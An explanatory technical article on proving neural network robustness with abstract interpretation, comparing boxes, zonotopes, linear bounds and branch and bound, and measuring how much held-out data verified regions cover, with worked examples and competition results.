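# Global robustness of neural networks: proofs by abstract interpretation and how much test data they cover

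## What do a test set and a proof each say about robustness?

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and gives it one label from a fixed list. The classifier is robust at an input if small changes to that input leave the label unchanged. Many classifiers are fragile. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a stop sign that an autonomous car can miss after someone lightly vandalises it. The same weakness in a malware detector would let an attacker avoid detection by making a minor edit to the program file.

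Engineers can look for such failures by testing, which means running the network on examples one at a time, or by verification, which means proving that the network gives every input in a set the same label. Many verification tools use abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that computes with simple shapes containing every value a program can reach. Most of the resulting proofs cover only a small region around a known example, but in use the network will receive inputs that nobody has listed. Claims of global robustness cover either every possible input or the distribution of data the network will receive. These two kinds of claim require quite different work to establish.

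### Scores, balls and adversarial examples

Formally, a classifier is a function $f$ that takes a vector $x$ of numbers and returns one score per class. A final step, softmax, often turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these serves as the network's confidence. The label is the class with the highest score:

$$F(x)=\arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

For MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, $x$ has 784 entries, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

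"Small change" needs a measure of distance. Verification work mostly uses the L-infinity distance, the largest change to any single entry. The perturbation ball around a reference input $x_0$ contains everything within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$:

$$B(x_0,\varepsilon)=\{x : \max_j |x_j-x_{0,j}|\le\varepsilon\}$$

With this distance the "ball" is a box with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. An adversarial example is an input inside the ball whose label differs from that of $x_0$. Local robustness at $x_0$ means that the ball contains none:

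$$\forall x\in B(x_0,\varepsilon):\; F(x)=F(x_0)$$

The definition is meaningful only for a suitable $\varepsilon$. Meng, Bai and colleagues (2022) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* that a negligible $\varepsilon$ reveals little about a network's real robustness, while a very large one admits inputs that should get a different label.

### Tests, attacks and proofs

Accuracy on a test set, a collection of labelled examples kept out of training, is the easiest evidence to get. It estimates how often the network is right on new data of the same kind, but the test set covers very little of any ball. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs, stores each image as 3,072 numbers on a scale of 256 steps. If $\varepsilon$ is two steps, each number can take five values, so the ball around one photograph holds up to about $10^{2147}$ images, and running the network on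 the photograph checks only one of them.

An attack searches the ball for an adversarial example, usually by following the slope of the scores towards another label. Finding one disproves local robustness, but a failed attack does not prove it, because the attack can miss examples that exist. *SoundnessBench* (2024) trained networks with planted counterexamples and counted as hidden only those that several strong attacks missed. Of its 26 models, 22 had at least seven hidden counterexamples, which tended to lie very close to the decision boundary, the surface where the top-scoring class changes. Because these counterexamples were planted, the figures do not indicate how common such points are in ordinary networks.

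A verifier takes a network, a region and a label, and tries to prove that the network gives that label to every point in the region. It can return a proof, return a counterexample, or run out of time or precision and return neither. The annual competition for these tools awards 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gives nothing for an undecided case, and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

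That heavy penalty protects soundness. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it proves or disproves every property it is asked to check. A program that always returned "unknown" would be sound but useless. Meng and colleagues point out that exact verification, which is both sound and complete, is NP-hard, so the running time of known methods can grow exponentially in the worst case. Tools for larger networks are commonly sound but incomplete, so a region they fail to prove robust may still be robust.

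A verification method that is sound on paper can still give wrong results when implemented in software. Ladner and colleagues recorded incorrect results or missing counterexamples for eight of the thirteen tools in 2026, ranging from 955 for Agate, an unfinished newcomer, down to one for the winner, α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 instances in the main track. Many proofs also assume exact real-number arithmetic, whereas deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, so a proof may not hold for the network as it actually runs. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order and precision of floating-point operations and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks fooled every verifier they tested. Somebody has to build such a network on purpose, so the finding probably matters most for models from an untrusted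 supplier.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

The obvious way to make local robustness global is to demand it at every point. Any two inputs within $\varepsilon$ of each other must then get the same label:

$$\forall x,x'\in X:\; \|x-x'\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; F(x)=F(x')$$

Here $X$ is the whole input space. This naive global property fails for every classifier with a decision boundary, as a one-dimensional example shows.

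Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a linear classifier on five numbers: 0.0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1.0 with label 1. The classifier switches from label 0 to label 1 at about 0.6946, so it labels all five correctly. The nearest training point, 0.7, is about 0.0054 from the switch, so the classifier is locally robust at every training point for any smaller $\varepsilon$. But however small $\varepsilon$ is, an input $\varepsilon/3$ below the switch and another $\varepsilon/3$ above it lie within $\varepsilon$ of each other and get different labels.

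More input dimensions do not avoid this problem. The straight line between any two inputs with different labels can be cut into steps shorter than $\varepsilon$, and at least one step must join two points with different labels. Digital inputs have a smallest possible change, and the property holds trivially when $\varepsilon$ is below it. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches that size, the same argument applies, and the property holds only for a network that gives every input the same label.

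Izza and Marques-Silva conclude from this that efforts to certify robustness are futile. That goes too far, because a proof that every number from 0.695 to 0.705 gets label 1 remains true whatever happens at 0.6946. Their argument does show that we can't infer "robust" from "robust at all the points we checked", an inference people easily make when they read a table of high scores.

Researchers have repaired the definition in three main ways:

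- They restrict the claim to inputs on which the network is confident, as Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, do, or let the network abstain near the boundary, as in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021).
- They state it as a probability, namely the chance that an input drawn from the data distribution is locally robust.
- They limit it to regions built from data, and claim nothing outside them.

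Each repair has a drawback. Izza and Marques-Silva object that a distribution inferred from a tiny fraction of the input space may be wrong, and that it makes strange inputs unlikely without excluding them. They also object to robustness claims for a fixed list of inputs, because anyone who knew the inputs in advance would not need a classifier. Regions are more general than lists, but a similar objection applies to them, because their usefulness depends on whether new data fall inside them.

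### Four measures that are easy to confuse

Papers measure the success of region-based proofs in several ways, and the same proofs can score high on one measure and very low on another. Suppose we submit $k$ regions $R_1,\dots,R_k$ to a verifier. Let $U$ be the union of the verified regions, where the verifier has proved that the network gives every point in the region the same label. Let $T$ be a set of held-out labelled points $(x,y)$ that were not used to build the regions.

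The verification rate is the share of submitted regions that the verifier proves:

$$\text{verification rate}=\frac{\#\{i: R_i \text{ verified}\}}{k}$$

In *NLP Verification*, a study of proofs for text classifiers, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this quantity verifiability. They warn that verifiability can reach 100% even when the verified regions contain no unseen sentences.

Test-set coverage addresses that gap. It is the share of held-out points that lie inside the verified regions:

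$$\text{test-set coverage}=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in T: x\in U\}}{|T|}$$

Casadio and colleagues' "generalisability" score has the same form, but they count machine-generated variations of sentences from the dataset, so their figures do not measure coverage of held-out data. Structural test coverage instead measures the share of a network's internal conditions, such as a neuron switching on, that a test set triggers.

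Volume coverage ignores the data and measures space:

$$\text{volume coverage}=\frac{\text{vol}(U\cap X)}{\text{vol}(X)}$$

Proofs can cover a large share of a two-dimensional input space. *When to Trust AI* (2023) describes a small network for which an algorithm proved the desired output on 94.3% of a square. With hundreds of dimensions, small boxes fill almost none of the space. A box with $\varepsilon=0.1$ around an MNIST digit fills at most $0.2^{784}$ of the input space, or about $10^{-548}$, and boxes around all 60,000 training images would still fill a share very close to zero. Most of that space is meaningless noise, so the tiny volume is not a great worry in itself, but it does mean that a set of local proofs doesn't cover "most inputs".

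Certified accuracy starts from the test points themselves. It is the share of them that the network classifies correctly and whose own perturbation ball the verifier proves:

$$\text{certified accuracy}=\frac{\#\{(x,y)\in T: F(x)=y \text{ and } B(x,\varepsilon)\text{ verified}\}}{|T|}$$

A small example shows how the four differ. In a square of side 10, a classifier gives label A to the left half and label B to the right half. Each of ten training points has a box with $\varepsilon=0.25$ around it, so every box has an area of 0.25. The boxes do not overlap. One box is centred 0.1 from the dividing line, so it crosses the line. A complete verifier proves that the classifier is robust on the other nine.

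The classifier then gets 17 of 20 held-out points right. Five of the 20 fall inside the nine verified boxes. Five of the 17 correct points lie so close to the dividing line that their own boxes cross it, leaving 12 correct points whose boxes do not.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verification rate | 9 of 10 boxes | 90% |
| Certified accuracy | 12 of 20 held-out points | 60% |
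| Test-set coverage | 5 of 20 held-out points | 25% |
| Volume coverage | 9 × 0.25 out of an area of 100 | 2.25% |

All four figures describe the same network. Shrinking the boxes to $\varepsilon=0.05$ would raise the verification rate to 100%, because the tenth box would no longer reach the line. But volume coverage would drop to 0.1%, and test-set coverage would fall towards zero unless the new points were very close to the old ones. A verification rate is therefore incomplete without the size of the regions.

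Certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two CIFAR-10 networks tested on 10,000 images each, with $\varepsilon=2/255$ and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The first had an ordinary accuracy of 83.54% and a certified accuracy of 66.04%, and the verifier timed out on 6.58% of the images. The corresponding figures for the second, a wider version, were 85.37%, 60.28% and 14.33%. The second network could be the more robust of the two despite its lower certified accuracy, because the verifier left more of its images undecided. A misclassified image is its own counterexample, so the timeouts presumably all fall on correctly classified images. Subtracting the certified images and the timeouts from the correctly classified ones leaves about 11% of images in each case that are known not to be robust. If the networks were robust on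 all the undecided images, the wider one would be robust on 74.6% of the test set and the first on 72.6%.

### A proved label can be the wrong label

One of the five covered points in the example could easily be among the three that the classifier gets wrong. The proof would still hold, because it shows only that the network gives the same label throughout the box, not that this label is correct for every point inside.

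Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, turned this into an attack. They took an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at $\varepsilon=0.4$ and altered digits within that limit to make people read them as different digits. The network kept its original answer, as certified. It agreed with human labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and 12% of those altered by hand. The changes made by hand altered the human reading in 88% of cases at $\varepsilon=0.4$, but in only 26% at $\varepsilon=0.3$. The problem is likely to be far smaller for photographs at 2/255, where a person can barely see the change.

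For text, nobody can inspect a verified region by eye, because software first converts each sentence into a vector and most vectors in the region correspond to no sentence. Casadio and colleagues imagine a verified region for questions about whether the user is talking to a human. The conversion could place "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" in the same region, although it does not ask that. The network would then provably treat it as a question about the chatbot's identity, and a higher verification rate would not reveal the mistake.

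## How does abstract interpretation prove that a whole region gets one label?

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) starts from an image of a handwritten 8 in which 84 pixels may each become brighter. The paper's tool, also called AI2, proved in a single pass through a convolutional network that every image in this region gets the label 8.

Such a pass works on shapes instead of individual images. It has three steps:

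1. Enclose the region in a shape that a manageable list of numbers can describe.
2. Push the shape through the network layer by layer. The shape after each layer must contain every value that the layer could produce from the shape before it.
3. Compare the scores in the final shape. If one label has the highest score at every point of that shape, the network gives that label to the whole region.

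The shapes usually include extra points that no real input produces. The proof is still sound, because a statement that holds for every point in a shape also holds for the points that real inputs produce. But the extra points make the method incomplete, because when the final comparison fails, the verifier cannot determine whether a real input caused the failure or only an extra point did.

Two operations make up most of the networks that researchers verify. An affine layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds constants, $y=Wx+b$. A convolutional layer, which slides a small grid of weights across an image, is affine too. After an affine layer usually come ReLU neurons, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero:

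$$\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$$

Suppose the verifier has shown that $z$ lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l \ge 0$, the ReLU returns $z$ unchanged, and if $u \le 0$, it returns 0. The verifier needs to approximate the ReLU only when $l<0<u$. Researchers call a neuron with such a range unstable.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Athavale and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs, two ReLU neurons and one output:

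$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)+\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

Both inputs range from 0 to 1, so the region is the unit square. Where $x_1\ge x_2$, both neurons are on and the output is $2x_1$. Elsewhere, only the first neuron is on and the output is $x_1+x_2$. Neither expression exceeds 2, and the output reaches 2 all along the edge $x_1=1$.

Suppose $f$ is the score for label A, and label B has a constant score of 2.4. The network then gives label B to every point in the square, because $f$ stays below 2.4 there. A verifier has to prove this without the case-by-case reasoning above, which would be infeasible for a network with thousands of neurons.

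### Boxes

A box records a lower and an upper limit for each number and nothing else. In an affine layer, a positive weight carries lower limits to lower limits, and a negative weight swaps the two. For inputs between $l_i$ and $u_i$, the limits of $\sum_i w_i x_i+b$ are:

$$\Big[\,b+\sum_i\min(w_il_i,w_iu_i),\;\; b+\sum_i\max(w_il_i,w_iu_i)\Big]$$

The ReLU rule is even simpler. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both limits and gets $[\max(0,l),\max(0,u)]$.

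On the unit square, $x_1+x_2$ lies in $[0,2]$ and $x_1-x_2$ lies in $[-1,1]$. After the ReLUs these become $[0,2]$ and $[0,1]$, so the output lies in $[0,3]$. The upper bound of 3 is above 2.4, so the proof fails.

An output of 3 would require $x_1+x_2=2$ and $x_1-x_2=1$ at the same time, but the first equation holds only when $x_2=1$ and the second only when $x_2=0$. The box rules don't detect this contradiction because boxes don't record how two numbers depend on the same input. Albarghouthi gives an extreme case, a network that adds $x$ to $-x$. Its output is always 0, but for $x$ between 0 and 1 the box rules return $[-1,1]$.

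### Zonotopes

A zonotope keeps that record. It writes every number in the network as a centre plus multiples of shared terms $e_1,e_2,\dots$, each of which may take any value from −1 to 1:

$$z=c_0+c_1e_1+c_2e_2+\dots+c_me_m$$

The value of $z$ ranges from $c_0 - (|c_1|+\dots+|c_m|)$ to $c_0 + (|c_1|+\dots+|c_m|)$. Two numbers that contain the same $e_i$ both change when $e_i$ changes. In two dimensions the resulting shape is a polygon with parallel opposite sides, such as a parallelogram.

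Affine layers cause no loss of precision. The verifier applies the weights to the centres and to the coefficients of each $e_i$, and opposite terms cancel. In Albarghouthi's example, $x$ and $-x$ add up to exactly 0.

An unstable ReLU does cause a loss, because its graph has a bend and a zonotope can only follow straight lines. The usual rule encloses the bend between two parallel lines. Their slope is that of the straight line from the graph's left end, $(l,0)$, to its right end, $(u,u)$:

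$$\lambda=\frac{u}{u-l}$$

The upper line runs through those two end points and never falls below the graph. The lower line, $\lambda z$, never rises above it, because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The vertical gap between the lines is $u(1-\lambda)$. The verifier takes the line halfway between them and adds a new term, $e_{\text{new}}$, to cover the distance to either side:

$$\text{ReLU}(z)\;\rightarrow\;\lambda z+\eta+\eta\,e_{\text{new}},\qquad \eta=\frac{u(1-\lambda)}{2}$$

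For the unit square, the inputs are $x_1=0.5+0.5e_1$ and $x_2=0.5+0.5e_2$. The affine layer gives:

$$x_1+x_2=1+0.5e_1+0.5e_2\in[0,2]$$

$$x_1-x_2=0.5e_1-0.5e_2\in[-1,1]$$

The sum is never negative, so it passes through its ReLU unchanged. The difference crosses zero with $l=-1$ and $u=1$, which gives $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=0.25$. Its ReLU becomes $0.25+0.25e_1-0.25e_2+0.25e_3$, and the output is:

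$$1.25+0.75e_1+0.25e_2+0.25e_3\in[0,\,2.5]$$

The upper bound has dropped from 3 to 2.5, because the two neurons respond to $e_2$ in opposite directions and half of its effect cancels. The bound is still above 2.4, so the proof fails again. Athavale and colleagues report $[0,3]$ for this zonotope because they use an error term of 0.5, twice as large as the rule requires. Their result is sound, but it makes zonotopes look no better than boxes in this example.

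Shared terms also help when comparing the final scores. Albarghouthi considers two scores, $2+e_1$ and $4+e_1+e_2$. Their ranges, $[1,3]$ and $[2,6]$, overlap, so the ranges alone don't determine which score is higher. Subtracting the first score from the second leaves $2+e_2$, which is at least 1, so the second label always has the higher score.

The drawback is that each unstable neuron adds another term, so the lists of coefficients become long in a large network. Tools sometimes merge or drop terms to stay fast, which makes the shape looser. Differential zonotopes extend this tracking of terms to two inputs at once.

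### Linear bounds

A triangle encloses the ReLU's graph more tightly than the parallel lines do. Its top edge lies on the upper parallel line, and its other two edges lie on the lines $0$ and $z$. General polyhedra, which are shapes defined by any set of linear inequalities, can represent this triangle exactly. But the verifier must then solve an optimisation problem to find the limits of each neuron, and the number of inequalities can grow exponentially.

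Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, found a compromise, which they built into a tool called DeepPoly. It stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each neuron, written in terms of earlier neurons, along with the neuron's numerical limits. An unstable ReLU gets these bounds:

$$\alpha z\;\le\;\text{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l},\qquad \alpha=0\text{ or }1$$

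DeepPoly chooses the lower line that encloses the smaller area, which is $0$ if $u\le -l$ and $z$ otherwise. For a neuron whose input ranges from −0.5 to 1, a box around the graph has an area of 1.5, the zonotope's parallelogram 0.5, and DeepPoly's triangle 0.375. The tightest triangle, which uses both lower lines, has an area of 0.25.

To bound an output, DeepPoly works backwards. It replaces each neuron with its linear bound until only the inputs remain, using the upper bound where the neuron has a positive weight and the lower bound where it has a negative one. For the unit square this gives:

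$$f\le(x_1+x_2)+\tfrac12(x_1-x_2)+\tfrac12=1.5x_1+0.5x_2+0.5\le 2.5$$

DeepPoly gives the same answer as the zonotope here because both methods use the same upper line. Its smaller area helps only when a calculation uses the lower line. For example, on the part of the square where $x_1\ge0.5$, DeepPoly proves that the output is at least 1, which is exact, while the zonotope proves only that it is at least $5/6$.

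The DeepPoly paper works through a deeper network that starts with the same sum and difference, for inputs between −1 and 1. Its two final scores have overlapping ranges, $[1,5.5]$ and $[0,2]$, but the first score is the sum of two neurons plus 1, and the second is one of those same neurons. Subtracting the second score from the first therefore leaves the other neuron plus 1. That neuron's value is a ReLU output, which is never negative, so the first score always exceeds the second by at least 1.

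### Cutting the region into pieces

Boxes, zonotopes and DeepPoly's linear bounds all fail to prove that $f$ stays below 2.4 on the whole square. The natural next step is to cut the square at $x_1=0.5$ and try to prove the bound on each half.

On the lower half, where $x_1$ runs from 0 to 0.5, the zonotope starts from $x_1=0.25+0.25e_1$. The difference $x_1-x_2$ now lies in $[-1,0.5]$, so $\lambda=1/3$ and $\eta=1/6$. The output is:

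$$\tfrac{10}{12}+\tfrac{4}{12}e_1+\tfrac{4}{12}e_2+\tfrac{2}{12}e_3\;\le\;\tfrac{20}{12}=\tfrac53$$

On the upper half, $x_1=0.75+0.25e_1$ and the difference lies in $[-0.5,1]$. This gives $\lambda=2/3$ and again $\eta=1/6$:

$$\tfrac{19}{12}+\tfrac{5}{12}e_1+\tfrac{2}{12}e_2+\tfrac{2}{12}e_3\;\le\;\tfrac{28}{12}=\tfrac73$$

Both bounds are below 2.4. Together the halves cover the square, so the network gives label B everywhere in it.

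| Region | True maximum of $f$ | Bound from boxes | Bound from zonotopes or DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole square | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Lower half, $x_1\le0.5$ | 1.5 | 2 | 5/3 ≈ 1.67 |
| Upper half, $x_1\ge0.5$ | 2 | 3 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |

The cut helps zonotopes because it shortens the range of the unstable neuron. The gap between the two parallel lines shrinks from 1/2 to 1/3, so the shape includes fewer extra points.

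Boxes succeed on the lower half but give no better bound than before on the upper half. More cuts along $x_1$ would not help, because the piece next to the edge $x_1=1$ would always get the bound 3. Cuts along $x_2$ do help, because a strip of width $w$ in that direction gets the bound $2+w$. Four equal strips bring the bound down to 2.25 and complete the proof. A verifier therefore has to choose its cuts well, and a shape that takes little computation can need more pieces than a precise one.

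This procedure is called branch and bound. The verifier bounds the scores on a region and discards the region if the bounds prove the label. Otherwise it branches, cutting the region in two and repeating the procedure on each part. It can also branch on a neuron instead of an input. In the example, the two cases are $x_1-x_2\ge0$ and $x_1-x_2<0$. The unstable ReLU is linear in each case, and the zonotope's output is exactly $1+e_1$ in the first and $1+0.5e_1+0.5e_2$ in the second. Both are at most 2, so splitting on one neuron gives the true maximum.

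Branching can turn an incomplete method into a complete one. When the verifier splits on neurons, a network with $k$ unstable ReLUs gives it at most $2^k$ cases to check, one for each combination of on and off. The network is affine on the inputs that produce a given combination, so linear optimisation can settle each case exactly. Running time grows with the number of cases, which can be enormous.

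Input splits rely on shrinking errors instead. If the label wins by at least some fixed margin throughout the region, the bounds on small enough pieces will be accurate enough to show it. This argument does not apply without a margin. For example, $f$ is at most 2 on the unit square, but zonotopes cannot prove this by splitting along the inputs. However small the piece at the corner $(1,1)$ is, it contains points with $x_1>x_2$ and points with $x_1<x_2$, so its neuron stays unstable and its upper bound stays slightly above 2.

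### Searching for counterexamples between proofs

If the region contains a real counterexample, dividing it cannot produce a proof. A verifier that only attempts proofs would keep dividing the area around the counterexample until it ran out of time, whereas an attack can often find the counterexample quickly.

Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, combined proofs and attacks in a tool called Charon. For an expected label $y$, Charon measures the lead over the strongest competing label:

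$$m(x)=f_y(x)-\max_{j\ne y}f_j(x)$$

It then works as follows:

1. Search the region for the input with the smallest lead, by following the slope of $m$ downwards.
2. If the lead there is zero or negative, report that input as a counterexample and stop.
3. Otherwise, try to prove the label for the region with boxes or zonotopes.
4. If the proof fails, cut the region in two and start again on each part.

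Even when the search finds no counterexample, the input with the smallest lead indicates where the proof is likely to be difficult. Charon uses that input to choose both the shape and the position of the cut. Its developers tuned these choices automatically on 12 queries about ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft.

A small network for the "exclusive or" function illustrates the procedure. The goal is to prove that every input with $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.7 gets label 1. The search finds no counterexample, but a zonotope fails to prove the full region. Charon then splits the region at $x_1=0.5$. A zonotope proves the left half but not the right, so Charon splits the right half at $x_2=0.42$ and proves the lower piece with boxes and the upper piece with a zonotope. The three proved pieces cover the original region, which completes the proof.

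Gradient search can miss a counterexample no matter how small the region becomes, so this procedure might never stop. Anderson and colleagues fix this by choosing a small positive number $\delta$ and counting any input with a lead of at most $\delta$ as a counterexample. They prove that Charon then always finishes, either with a proof or with an input that violates the property or comes within $\delta$ of violating it. This guarantee, which they call $\delta$-completeness, is weaker than ordinary completeness because Charon may reject a robust region if some input in it has a lead of at most $\delta$. A smaller $\delta$ makes that less likely.

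Charon was tested on 602 queries about seven image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. On the 585 queries about fully connected networks, it solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, which used branch and bound without a counterexample search, and 16.6 times as many as the solver-based tool Reluplex. Some of this advantage came from counterexamples, of which Charon found 123, Reluplex one and ReluVal none. Charon was also better at proving robustness than ReluVal, which solved only 35% to 70% of the queries that Charon solved where the network was robust.

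### From AI2 to the verifiers that lead now

AI2 showed in 2018 that abstract interpretation could handle realistic image classifiers, including convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons. It cut a zonotope where a neuron's input was zero, applied the ReLU to each part, and enclosed the results in a new zonotope, rather than using the sloped lines described above. It could also keep a limited number of parts separate, which gave tighter bounds but took longer. When Anderson and colleagues rebuilt AI2 and allowed it 64 separate parts, it timed out on every query about their convolutional network.

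The rule with slope $u/(u-l)$ came from a successor called DeepZ. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) reported that DeepZ reached a "verification accuracy" of 97% on a network with 88,500 hidden units, for $\varepsilon=0.1$. DeepPoly followed in 2019 and added proofs for rotated images. A single shape enclosing every rotation of an image was too loose to prove the label, so Singh and colleagues divided the range of angles into small intervals and proved the label for each one.

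Today's strongest verifiers combine these techniques and run them on graphics processors. The main track of the 2026 competition had 24 benchmarks, each worth up to 100 points. Ladner and colleagues list α,β-CROWN first with 2,344.0 points, Vibecheck second with 2,278.6 and PyRAT third with 1,813.6.

α,β-CROWN uses linear bounds much like DeepPoly's, but tunes them for each query. Any lower line $\alpha z$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 is sound, so the tool can adjust the slopes step by step until the final bound is as tight as possible. It combines this with branch and bound and includes the condition from each neuron split in the calculation of the bounds. PyRAT is closer to AI2 and DeepZ, since it relies on several kinds of zonotope. It splits the inputs of small networks and the neurons of larger ones. Vibecheck mixes zonotopes, tuned linear bounds, exact solvers and branch and bound.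 Its developers produced it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues recorded no incorrect results for either Vibecheck or PyRAT.

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs one gradient-based attack, then tries linear bounds with and without tuned slopes, and does no splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples against 1,182 for α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs against 1,982. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple has results for 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN for all 24. But the gap is far wider for proofs, which suggests that simple attacks already find most of the counterexamples these tools can find, while many of the proofs depend on splitting.

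## Do regions verified around known examples contain new examples?

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, measured the L-infinity distance between every two MNIST images of the same digit. For every digit, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest radius used in the 2021 verification competition. Balls of that radius around the training images therefore contain no other image of the same digit, and Geng and colleagues report that they cover 0% of test images. Coverage would stay at 0% even if a better verifier could prove robustness in every ball.

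The distances are large because L-infinity distance depends only on the pixel that differs most. If one person writes a 1 slightly further to the right than another, some pixel at the edge of the stroke is nearly black in one image and nearly white in the other. The distance is then close to 1, however similar the digits look. An adversarial change moves all 784 pixels a little, each in the direction that makes the correct label less likely, and the effects add up. If a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, moving every pixel by 0.05 can shift it as much as turning 39 pixels of average weight from black to white.

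### Adversarial examples limit the radius

Larger balls would eventually reach the test images, but a verifier can't prove a ball that contains an adversarial example. Let $a_i$ be the distance from training image $x_i$ to the nearest input with a different label, and let $\varepsilon_i$ be the radius of the ball around $x_i$. A proved ball covers a test image $t$ only if:

$$\|t-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon_i<a_i$$

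So at least one training image must be closer to the test image than to its own nearest adversarial example, even if the best radius is chosen separately for each training image.

Geng and colleagues show a test image that lies outside any region that could be verified around its closest training image. They took a handwritten 1 from the test set and found the closest training image. The network labels an altered version of that training image as an 8 at a distance of only 0.2, and the test image is further away. Within the same distance, the verifier found counterexamples for three different wrong labels.

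Training can push adversarial examples further from the original images. The MNIST classifier that Tramèr and colleagues attacked was provably robust at $\varepsilon=0.4$ for most test images, eight times the competition's largest radius. The 0% result therefore may not hold for every network. But Tramèr and colleagues also showed, by altering digits by hand, that a ball this large may contain images that deserve a different label.

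Boxes cover more when the input has few dimensions. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) plotted a two-dimensional slice of the inputs to ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Verified boxes around just three reference points covered 4.23% of the area where the advice is "weak left". For images, both papers replace boxes with regions defined by neuron activation patterns. One such region covered 84% of the test images of the digit 1.

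### One region for a whole cluster

Another way to reach new inputs is to draw one region around a group of similar examples. *DeepSafe* (Gopinath, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this with k-means, which divides points into $k$ clusters around $k$ centres. It started with as many clusters as there were labels, then split any cluster with mixed labels until every cluster had only one label.

Gopinath and colleagues set the radius of each ball to the average distance of the cluster's members from its centre, because a ball reaching the farthest member could extend into sparse areas where the correct label is doubtful. They ran Reluplex on the densest clusters, with a limit of 12 hours for each.

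The results were much better for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, than for MNIST. About 2.7 million labelled ACAS Xu inputs formed 7,100 clusters with more than one member. Reluplex proved 18 of the 40 densest clusters robust and found counterexamples in six. For MNIST, 60,000 images formed 4,524 clusters, with 3,029 images left on their own. Reluplex proved none of the ten densest clusters robust. It found counterexamples for every wrong label in eight of them and for all but one wrong label in the other two.

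The 18 proofs also cover less space than the clusters do. Gopinath and colleagues formed the ACAS Xu clusters with ordinary straight-line distance, which Reluplex cannot handle. They instead verified the diamond-shaped region in which the differences from the centre, added over all five inputs, come to at most the radius. The diamond lies inside the ball and fills only about 5% of it:

$$\frac{2^5/5!}{8\pi^2/15}\approx 0.05$$

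It is unknown how many new flight situations these regions would contain. Gopinath and colleagues clustered all the labelled data, including the test set, so they had no unseen inputs left for measuring coverage.

### Boxes for sentences

Casadio and colleagues applied similar ideas to text and did try to measure how many new inputs the regions contain. Their main dataset has 3,400 training questions that should make a chatbot disclose that it is not human. Each question is converted to a vector of 30 numbers and classified by a small network with 128 hidden neurons. The network labels 93.57% of test sentences correctly.

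They compared four kinds of region:

- **Cubes.** Each question gets its own perturbation ball, with $\varepsilon=0.005$ or $\varepsilon=0.05$.
- **A single box.** One box encloses all 3,400 questions, then shrinks to exclude sentences of the other class.
- **Clustered boxes.** K-means divides the questions into 50 to 250 clusters, and each cluster gets a box.
- **Boxes around reworded sentences.** Each question gets a box that encloses it and several edited versions of it.

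The shrinking procedure removes the unwanted sentences from the box one at a time. For each of the 30 dimensions, it calculates how many wanted sentences would be lost if the nearest side of the box moved just past the unwanted one. It then moves the side that loses the fewest. Casadio and colleagues point out that because the side barely passes the unwanted sentence, very similar points can remain inside the box. If the network correctly gives those points the other label, no verifier can prove that the whole box has the wanted label.

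They also rotated the coordinates so that the axes follow the directions in which the data vary most. Suppose the data lie along the diagonal from (0,0) to (1,1). An unrotated box around them has an area of 1 and is almost entirely empty, while a box rotated to follow the diagonal can be extremely thin and still contain all the data.

Each reworded box starts from a sentence such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?" Simple rules produce six variants of it, for example by deleting a word or changing "are" to "were". The original and its variants give seven vectors, and the box is the smallest one that contains them all.

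### Boxes that are easy to prove contain few new sentences

To test the regions, Casadio and colleagues generated 144,500 new sentences by making 11 kinds of small edits to the training questions. "Containment" means the share of these sentences that lie inside at least one box, whether or not a verifier has proved that box. They used ERAN, an incomplete verifier based on abstract interpretation, and Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex.

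| Region | Average volume | Verification rate, ERAN | Verification rate, Marabou | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | $10^{-60}$ | 88.67% | – | 1.95% |
| Cubes, $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $10^{-30}$ | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Boxes around word edits | $1.3\times10^{-30}$ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Boxes around 250 clusters | $6.4\times10^{-22}$ | 0.41% | – | – |
| Single shrunk box | $7.6\times10^{-11}$ | 0% | – | 50.91% |

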